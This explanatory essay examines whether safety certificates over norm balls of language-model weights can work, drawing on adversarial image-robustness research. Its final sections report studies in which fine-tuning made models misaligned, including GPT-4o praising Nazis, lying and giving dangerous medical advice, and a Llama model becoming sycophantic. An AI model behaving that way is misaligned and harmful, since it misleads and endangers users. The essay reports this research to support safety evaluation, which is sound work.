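# Norm balls as threat models: what image robustness teaches about safety guarantees over model weights

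## What a certificate over a ball of models would claim

A language model computes its answers using a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train them further, and the changed model may behave differently from the one the developer tested. One proposed remedy is a certificate over a ball of models, which is a proof that every set of weights within a stated distance of the released set keeps a stated safety property. A ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a centre, which here is the released set of weights.

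A ball of models borrows a construction from research on image recognition, with weights in place of pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a change to an image too small to see can alter the label a neural network gives it. Researchers called these altered images adversarial examples. To prove anything about them, they confined the attacker to a small ball around each image. Critics then objected that real attackers don't keep to that limit.

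### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of numbers (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function. People usually call both sets "the weights" and write them together as θ. A model with n weights is then a single point in n-dimensional space. The leading models have upwards of a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning methods by the AI company Thinking Machines.

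Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as a law firm's contracts or a set of worked maths problems. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It takes the model from θ to θ + Δθ, where Δθ has as many entries as θ, so a firm that wants ten fine-tuned versions has to store ten full-size models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs much less storage. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the trainer keeps W₀ fixed, learns two thin matrices B (d × r) and A (r × k), and uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The rank r can be very small. In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a square matrix of side 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while at r = 4 the two thin matrices have 98,304 between them. With that rank, and by changing only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file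 they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, so a certificate that didn't cover it would miss much of what customers do.

Once training ends, the user can add BA to W₀ and keep only the sum, so a LoRA model is a point in the same space as the original, at a measurable distance from it. Low rank restricts the directions in which the model can move but not how far it can move, because it doesn't limit the size of the entries in B and A.

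A certificate that covers more than one model would be useful because models change after they are tested. A developer tests θ and releases it, a customer fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples, and the public then uses some θ' that nobody at the developer has seen. Test results for θ do not automatically apply to θ'. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which calls fine-tuning the dominant way of deploying language models, notes that training on maths problems alone can break the safety guardrails. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) argues that retesting every θ' is often impractical because of computing demands, time limits or inaccessible training data. It proposes that the publisher instead prove a property of a region of weights once, in advance, and let third parties tune freely inside that region. It cites a precedent in medicine,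 where the US Food and Drug Administration has guidelines for pre-planned model updates whose safety the manufacturer can show beforehand.

### Norms and balls

To say that θ' lies near θ, one needs a number for the gap between them. The usual choice is a norm of the difference. For a list of numbers v, the p-norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three versions of it recur in the image literature. Suppose a model had just three weights, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and fine-tuning moved them to (0.5, −0.9, 1.6). The difference is (0, 0.3, −0.4). The L0 distance counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. (L0 is a norm only by courtesy, since the formula breaks down at p = 0.) The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4.

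A perturbation ball, or norm ball, is the set of all points whose distance from the centre is at most ε, the radius. The ball is round under L2 and a box under L∞, because L∞ lets each coordinate move by up to ε whatever the others do. The choice of norm hardly matters with three weights, but with eight billion it matters so much that a radius is meaningless without it. If every weight shifts by 0.001, the L∞ distance is 0.001, while the L2 distance is about 89, the same as if one weight had moved by 89 and the rest had stayed put.

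### Threat models

A ball is one way to specify a threat model, a statement of what an attacker or later user wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. They do so because a claim of robustness with no stated limits on the attacker is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could overwrite the network. An attacker of an image classifier might want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. By default, they assume the attacker knows everything about how the defence works.

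In a norm-ball threat model for weights, the "attacker" is often an ordinary customer who means no harm. The ball specifies only this person's capability, which is to end up with any weights within ε of θ and no others.

Carlini and colleagues also say that critics should judge a defence within its stated limits. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of size up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a small L∞ change outside that range is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim. The same rule has the uncomfortable consequence that a certificate over model weights remains true even if a customer's fine-tuned model lands outside the ball and behaves terribly.

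### Certificates, sound and complete

A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound with stated confidence, that a property holds at every point of a stated set. Most of the difficulty is in covering every point, because random sampling can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Sampling models near θ has the same weakness. *AsFT* (2025), for instance, defines a "safety basin" as the region around a model where its safety score stays acceptable, but varies the weights along only two randomly drawn directions, so the basin is a two-dimensional slice of a space with billions of dimensions. A certificate over a ball would have to cover every direction, including the most damaging one.

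*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a certifier for images as a procedure that takes an image and a radius, and returns 1 if it can certify that the ball of that radius around the image contains no adversarial examples, and 0 if it cannot. A sound certifier never returns 1 wrongly. A complete certifier returns 0 only when it has found an adversarial example in the ball. An incomplete certifier may also return 0 because it failed to find a proof, so a 0 is not evidence that the ball contains an adversarial example. Complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it in polynomial time, and existing complete methods do not scale well to networks of modern size. In practice, people use incomplete certifiers, some of which are deterministic. Others use random sampling and accept a small, stated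 probability that a certificate is false.

Someone judging a certificate over weights should first ask whether the certifier is sound. An unsound certifier can approve a ball that contains an unsafe model, whereas an incomplete one fails to certify some balls that are safe.

### The image claim and the weight-space claim

Write F for an image classifier, x for an image and x' for an altered version of it. Write θ for the released weights, θ' for changed ones and S(θ') for a safety score, where higher is safer. The two claims are then:

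Image claim: for every x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x') = F(x).

Weight-space claim: for every θ' with ‖θ' − θ‖ ≤ ε, S(θ') ≥ τ.

A persona-safety verdict is a weight-space claim in which S measures the safety of the persona, the character a language model presents in its answers. The verdict's domain is the set of models it covers. Anyone writing a verdict has to choose five things.

| Part | Image claim | Weight-space claim |
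|---|---|---|
| Centre | one image, x | the released weights, θ |
| Distance | a norm on pixel changes | a norm on weight changes |
| Radius | ε, in units of pixel value | ε, in units of weight value |
| Property | the label the classifier gives | the safety score S |
| Threshold | none: labels match or they don't | τ |

A sceptic would say that the similar formulas make the weight-space claim look stronger than it is, and I think they would be partly right. The image claim requires only a check that two labels agree, not that they are correct, so a classifier that calls a cat a dog can be certifiably robust in doing so. The weight-space claim needs a way to score safety. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) writes a benchmark score as a function of the weights: run the model on a set of prompts, have a judge mark each answer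 0 or 1, and take the average. A proof about such a score can be no better than the prompts and the judge, and it is hard to decide what the judge should count as a safe persona.

The centres also differ. An image certificate holds at one image, so each new image needs its own certificate. A weight certificate has a single centre per release, so the developer could devote far more resources to it. Every ball around θ contains θ itself, so if S(θ) is below τ, no ball around θ can be certified.

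The closest published form of the weight-space claim is the "locally invariant domain" of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which is a connected region T of weight space, containing θ, in which every θ' meets a required average score. (They count lower scores as better, so their inequality runs the other way.) They point out that the region containing only θ always qualifies if θ does, but it rules out all fine-tuning. They therefore look for the largest region they can certify, in practice often a box in which each weight has its own permitted interval. Their language-model experiments certified only a single linear layer on top of frozen text representations.

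They also account for the difference between the score in the definition, which is an average over all the prompts the model might meet, and the score in a test, which is an average over a finite sample. For scores between 0 and 1 and N independently drawn prompts, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the sample average must exceed the threshold by √(ln(1/β) / 2N) for the certificate to hold with confidence 1 − β. With 1,000 prompts and 99% confidence, this margin is about 0.048, so to certify a score of 0.95, the proven worst-case average on the sample must be about 0.998.

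The whole scheme works in a small enough world. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certified boxes of weights for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and reward, in grid games such as Frozen Lake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. An agent counts as safe if its preferred action is permitted in every square where some action is dangerous. One can list all those squares and actions, so checking the property requires neither a judge nor a sample, but nobody has such a list for conversation.

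### Limiting outputs instead of weights

One can also build the domain from what models do. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and KL divergence measures how far one such distribution departs from another. For a changed model Q and an original P it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

summed over all answers y, in units called nats. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swap the coins and the result is about 0.51. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and because it depends on the order it is not a distance in the strict sense. A specification has to give the order as well as the limit.

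An output budget is a limit ρ on this divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train models that are more robust to later fine-tuning. The method trains the original model to maximise the lowest average reward among all Q whose divergence from it, averaged over prompts, is at most ρ. The paper does not certify the result, but an output-based certificate would cover the same set, guaranteeing that S(Q) ≥ τ for every Q within the budget.

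The budget is averaged over prompts so that a customer's fine-tune can change answers a lot on the customer's own task. But a budget of 0.01 nats also allows a model to depart from the original by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand, if it matches the original on all the others. If those are the prompts where safety is at stake, the budget provides little protection. A separate limit on each prompt would prevent this, but it would also exclude many fine-tunes that customers legitimately want.

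A small ball around an image had a rationale, because a person looking at x' would still see what was in x, so the right label had not changed. People can't make the same check by looking at weights, and there is no reason to presume that a small change in them is harmless. The set of models needs a different justification, presumably that it contains the models customers will actually make. If the radius is too small, the certificate applies to models nobody will use, and if it is too large, the set includes unsafe models, so no safety certificate can hold for all of it. Does a ball, or an output budget, pick out a set of models worth certifying?

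## What image research learned about perturbation balls

Image-classification researchers have argued over the same question, about images rather than models, since at least 2018. They adopted the ball to get around a labelling problem. Testing a classifier on an altered image requires its correct label, and people can't label every possible alteration. But if small changes don't change the correct label, researchers can give every image in a small ball the label of the image at its centre. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. Nobody knows how to write "looks the same to a person" as a formula, so researchers use ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε instead, which a computer can check quickly.

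Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 grey pixels), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 × 32 colour pixels) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, common L∞ radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight levels.

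L∞ was first preferred because a digital sensor rounds brightness to the nearest level and can't register a smaller change in any one pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports this reasoning and calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary. Goodfellow (2018) gives a more practical reason in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Under L0, L2 and L1 (the sum of all the changes), a handwritten digit can be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself, but under L∞ the different digits in his examples are almost as far apart as two images can be.

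According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the perturbation ball meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and they hoped its solutions would also solve harder problems. In practice, the best solutions were trained directly on the score and didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack.

### What attackers do instead

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had adopted the same rules. The attacker receives a random test image, may add any change of norm up to ε, and wins if the label changes. Security was the stated motive for many of these papers, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who are bound by such rules. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit.

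| Class of action | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image, changed so that nobody could tell | no compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to a person | a banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
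| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain payload | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers want the match and will accept an ugly copy. A spammer builds the message from scratch, so there is no starting image to stay close to. Papers on defences often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign that has been knocked over. Knocking over the sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

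In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images.

To show how much the ball leaves out, researchers tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which had withstood every attempt to break it within an L∞ radius of 0.3. The defence's accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle was nearly as effective, needing a median of six tries. Both changes lie far outside the ball, so neither refutes the defence's claim, but a person who wanted to fool the classifier would have tried something like them first.

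Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who also co-authored the critique, concede that the ball is a highly limited threat model. They defend its use by arguing that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues say that robustness within the ball is necessary but not sufficient for a classifier to be safe for security-critical use. They also list reasons for studying robustness that involve no attacker, such as its links to better transfer learning and to predictions that people can interpret. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to those reasons, and direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security.

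The minimal-requirement argument works if the realistic attacker can do everything the ball allows. The pirate can, since someone free to crop a video can also shift each pixel slightly. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign cannot make most of the changes in the ball. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the ball is not only too strict on attackers but also too generous, because it assumes they control every pixel.

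With weights, the argument holds for a saboteur who has a copy of the model and can set each weight to any value. It is weaker for a law firm that fine-tunes the model on its contracts, because the contracts shape how the weights change, and customers' training might never reach an unsafe model elsewhere in the ball. Failing to certify the ball would then still be a reason to worry about saboteurs, but it would be little evidence of risk from customers.

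### Near in norm, different to the eye

Even if some attacker did need to make only unnoticeable changes, the ball might be a poor description of which changes are unnoticeable. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) separates the claim that a small distance is *necessary* for two images to look alike, which would put every lookalike inside the ball, from the claim that it is *sufficient*, which would make everything inside the ball a lookalike.

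Earlier work had already shown that a small norm distance is not necessary for two images to look alike. A small photograph looks much the same after a slight rotation or shift, but nearly every pixel has a new value. In two CIFAR-10 examples that Sharif and colleagues measured, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. That is far more than the limits normally used in attack papers.

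To test sufficiency they ran three online studies with 399 people in all, one study for each norm. One group labelled unaltered images. Another labelled images altered to fool a neural network, and a third labelled images altered by a similar amount but with the aim of fooling people as well. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Norm and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
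|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One change leaves a digit perfectly clear, while another at about the same distance turns it into a different digit. People who saw the altered digits were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as the first group was in its right ones. The L∞ result is less damning than it looks, because 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that later became standard on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller radius might rule out changes that fool people, but add that it might also rule out the attacks the ball was supposed to cover.

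A better measure of similarity would solve the problem, but no one has one. Sharif and colleagues tried SSIM, a measure of image quality that other researchers had found to agree with human judgement. Two photographs of different animals scored 0.89 out of 1, while a photograph and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help either. Requiring an image to meet two conditions excludes every lookalike that either condition wrongly excludes, while requiring it to meet only one of them admits every different-looking image that either wrongly admits.

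A more general obstacle is that constructing a distance aligned with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves. In the paper, a distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. The result follows because, with such a distance and one labelled example of each class, you could correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example.

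Mangal and colleagues defend the ball with much the same observation, that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning. The obvious alternative is to use a second neural network to test whether two images are alike, but an attacker could then fool both networks, and a certificate that relied on the second would be unsound. They also point out that the ball is useful for building other sets. The rotated versions of an image don't form a ball in pixel space, but the angle is a single number, so one can certify every angle within an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball.

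This is a good argument for using sets that one can write down, but a weaker one for using balls of pixel values, because an interval of angles is just as formal and better describes what happens to real photographs. *CertMask* (2025) certifies classifiers against square patches that cover 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture, at any position and with any content. Such a patch is a fair model of a sticker, but no small L∞ ball would contain it, because it may completely change the pixels it covers.

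Outside images, human eyesight can't justify the use of an Lp norm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), whose examples include records of network traffic, notes that the norm can also serve as a somewhat arbitrary limit on what attackers can do, which people then have to justify from knowledge of the domain. The paper adds another limit, which keeps each feature, such as the rate of packets, within the range already observed for that class of traffic. Eyesight can't justify a norm ball over model weights either, so that limit also has to be justified from knowledge of the domain.

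### Images whose right label changes inside the ball

If the ball is too large, a classifier can be certified as robust and still make errors inside the ball that the certificate doesn't reveal. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns image x into a picture of something else. If a classifier keeps the same label throughout a ball of radius ε around x, and ε is larger than ε*(x), then the classifier must be wrong somewhere in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues use the term invariance-based adversarial examples for these errors, in which the image's meaning changes but the classifier's label doesn't.

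Researchers tested whether changes within a norm ball could make people read an MNIST digit as a different one. An automated method took a digit, found the training image of a different digit that was closest to it after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to match that image as closely as the radius allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

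The next test used a certified classifier, with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it applied to the original labels, which were no longer right for many images in the ball.

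Training networks to be robust made this kind of error more common. On the automatically generated images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at larger radii did worse on these images, and that even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

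A classifier can be this wrong and still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, which leaves few images in between one digit and another. MNIST also contains shortcuts, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to predict whether an image is an 8 but has little to do with what makes an 8. Small changes to each pixel barely affect that number.

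These results bear directly on a theorem by Mangal and colleagues about what a certificate implies for accuracy under attack. A classifier's verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that it both labels correctly and certifies. The theorem shows that no attacker confined to the ball can push accuracy below this share, on average over all the images the classifier might receive, provided that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays the same throughout the ball around each image. Mangal and colleagues describe the first assumption as well supported by evidence, and the second as feasible because of the first.

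On MNIST at radius 0.4, the first assumption looks plausible, since images of different digits tend to differ almost completely in at least one pixel. The hand-made images show that the second is false. The gap between two classes in a dataset contains images that nobody collected, and people may have firm opinions about what they show. Someone certifying a ball of models could make the same mistake by checking that the known safe and unsafe models are far apart, then assuming that everything near a safe one is safe.

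Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST, an extreme case, because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at a large radius. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. No classifier at the time was robust anywhere near that distance, so the conflict had not yet arisen on ImageNet.

### One norm at a time

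A certificate under one norm may guarantee very little under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple task in which a classifier must predict whether y is +1 or −1. It receives one strong feature, which equals y most of the time, and a large number d of weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise but averages η·y, where η is small and proportional to 1/√d. The sum of the weak features also reveals y.

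An L∞ attacker with radius 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η, enough to make them all point to the wrong answer, but can hardly move the strong one. An L1 attacker with radius 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but then can't change the others. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, the same as always answering +1. They prove a similar result for L∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

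Real networks show a milder version of this. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Training against both attacks in each pair raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. But separate certificates for each kind of attack don't cover an attacker who combines them. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, at half strength each or in some other proportion, lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%.

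*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) concludes that any single, simple type of perturbation is probably not enough, and mentions attacks that are hard even to describe mathematically, such as fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects.

Robustness does carry over to some extent to threat models a network wasn't trained for, though more in some directions than in others. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models, most of them with some defence, and found that the networks trained on adversarial examples were the most robust, including under threat models they hadn't been trained for. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, a network trained only against L1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attack, where an undefended one kept none. How much robustness carries over has to be measured in each case, because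 a certificate does not cover it.

Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences changed with the radius ε, so reporting results at only one radius could make a method look better than its rival, depending on the radius chosen. They recommend plotting accuracy against all radii. Anyone comparing two certified language models at one radius should expect the same problem.

### Where image robustness stands

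Unlike other defences, a sound certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that had been tested only against attacks their inventors had thought of, and that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Mangal and colleagues regard escaping this cycle of defence and attack as the main reason to certify, but they admit that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and that certified defences are not widely used.

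The loss of accuracy is one likely reason. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares recent methods that certify without sampling. On MNIST at 0.3, its own method certifies 94% of test images and labels 99% of unaltered ones correctly. On CIFAR-10, the two figures are 65% and 79% at 2/255, and 36% and 54% at 8/255. The best certified figure at 8/255 among the methods compared is 40%, from a network with 55% ordinary accuracy. That network mislabels 45% of unaltered images, so an attacker who simply submits unaltered images (the test set attack) would succeed in about two tries on average.

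Networks without proofs of robustness do much better at the same radius. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports one that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, since a stronger attack might exist, whereas a certified 40% can't fall. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%. The paper estimates that matching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips.

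From the trend across many training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the networks became. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because in roughly one case in ten the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier that labels those pictures as people do is therefore marked wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same error on MNIST, and this study found it at the standard radius on the standard benchmark.

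On ImageNet the provable radii are small. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports results at L2 radii from 0.25 to 1.0, and finds that methods built on diffusion models (image generators) still certify the most pictures but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of L2 size 1.0, spread evenly, moves each value by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is two thirds of one brightness level. The certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, as long as the total L2 size stays within the radius. But swapping the goldfinch for a pineapple took a change 19 times as large as the 1.0 radius, and shifting a much smaller CIFAR-10 picture took one at least 15 times as large.

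Network size is becoming less of an obstacle to certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites another 2026 paper that extends Lipschitz-based certificates to image models with a billion parameters. These certificates rely on a bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a network's internal features instead of only its final label, and applies the result to matching pictures with captions as well as to classification.

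Mangal and colleagues argue that certification works best when developers train the network from the start to be easy to certify. The leading methods of the time could take five minutes per image on a small network that hadn't been trained this way, and they still reached an answer for at most 80% of images. A developer who trains a language model as usual and looks for a certificate only at release faces this harder problem.

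Classifiers that are robust inside the ball do not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42% to 62%. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently give different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

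Those figures are near 50% partly because of the test's design. On every image, one classifier of the pair must match the person's choice and the other must not. That fixes the average, but one of the four could still have done much better than the rest, and none did. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in making the images. They matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The images had been chosen because robust classifiers disagreed about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. The measured gap is still hard to reconcile with the hope that solving the toy problem would solve the real one.

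### Five questions to put to any ball

The dispute over images leaves questions that apply to any ball, including a ball of language models or an output budget.

1. **What does the ball stand for?** For images it stood for "looks the same to a person", and critics could test that by asking people. Whoever proposes a ball of weights has to say what it represents in terms definite enough for critics to test that too.

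2. **Does it contain what a real actor would do?** The pirate's cropped video and the knocked-over stop sign were both outside the ball. The matching test for weights is to collect real fine-tuned models, harmless and harmful, and count how many are inside. If most are outside, the minimal-requirement argument is the only one left, and it needs an actor who could reach any point in the ball.

3. **Does the property make sense for every member?** The MNIST certificate guaranteed the old label for digits that had become different digits. A certificate that a model's persona stays *the same* would have a similar fault if the ball included models that customers had properly retrained to play some other character. A certificate that the persona stays *safe* avoids this, provided that the test for safety still works on models that answer in a new way.

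4. **Are the norm and the radius more than convention?** L∞ came from the rounding in digital cameras, and 8/255 became the standard on CIFAR-10 even though some images at that distance have changed their meaning. If a different norm or a slightly different radius would reverse the verdict, the verdict depends on a choice that needs its own defence.

5. **Is the provable radius large enough to matter?** A certifier can report a true radius that is too small to cover anything people do, as with two thirds of a brightness level. Methods such as randomized smoothing, which researchers have already carried into weight space to certify a watermark, produce a number whether or not it is useful. The number to set beside it is the distance that ordinary fine-tuning covers, measured in the same norm.

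## Stating what must stay true of the persona

Image labels can be checked for an exact match, but a language model answers in free text, and two safe answers to the same question may share hardly any words. Requiring identical answers would rule out fine-tuning. Anyone certifying a persona therefore needs a measurable substitute for "the persona is safe". The main candidates are how often the model refuses harmful requests, how a judge scores its answers to open questions, what its internal activations look like, and how it behaves as an agent carrying out tasks.

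Research since 2025 has found that these measures often don't rise and fall together, so it matters which one a certificate uses.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment.

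Betley and colleagues trained one control model on secure code written for the same requests, and another on the flawed code but with users who requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the cause of the misalignment was presumably what the flawed code implied about its author's intentions.

The misaligned model misbehaved at a rate of 20% on a selected set of questions but 6% on 48 preregistered ones, a gap that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes to selection. Other studies have reproduced the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four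 open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even a rank-1 LoRA can cause the effect.

A customer who tested such a model only on their own task would miss the wider change. The certified property therefore has to cover prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

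### Refusal rates

The oldest measure counts how often a model refuses a fixed list of harmful requests. StrongREJECT, a common benchmark, has 313 such requests. Refusals are easy to recognise. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two automated judges agreed with human labels on whether an answer was a refusal in 182 and 183 of 185 cases. They agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 178 and 177.

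A model can be poor at refusing harmful requests and still have a mostly decent persona. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse such requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on 44 open questions, all in a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version became after the same fine-tuning. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had found that their insecure-code model gave more harmful answers to harmless questions than a model trained to comply with harmful requests.

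The reverse also happens. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sycophantic answers. A judge then scored the model's sycophancy at 89% or higher, but only 8% of the attacks in HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, succeeded. A certificate based on HarmBench would have shown little wrong with the model, even though it had learned to flatter its users.

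### Judged answers to open questions

Researchers who study emergent misalignment mostly use a test from Betley and colleagues. The model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 30 times each. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In Vetter and colleagues' version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

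The coherence rule keeps gibberish from counting as malice, but it also gives a perfect safety score to a model that produces only gibberish. This matters more for a ball than for a single model, because a large enough ball contains many broken models. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling a new answer whenever one is incoherent. A certificate has to specify whether incoherent answers are counted as non-malicious or resampled.

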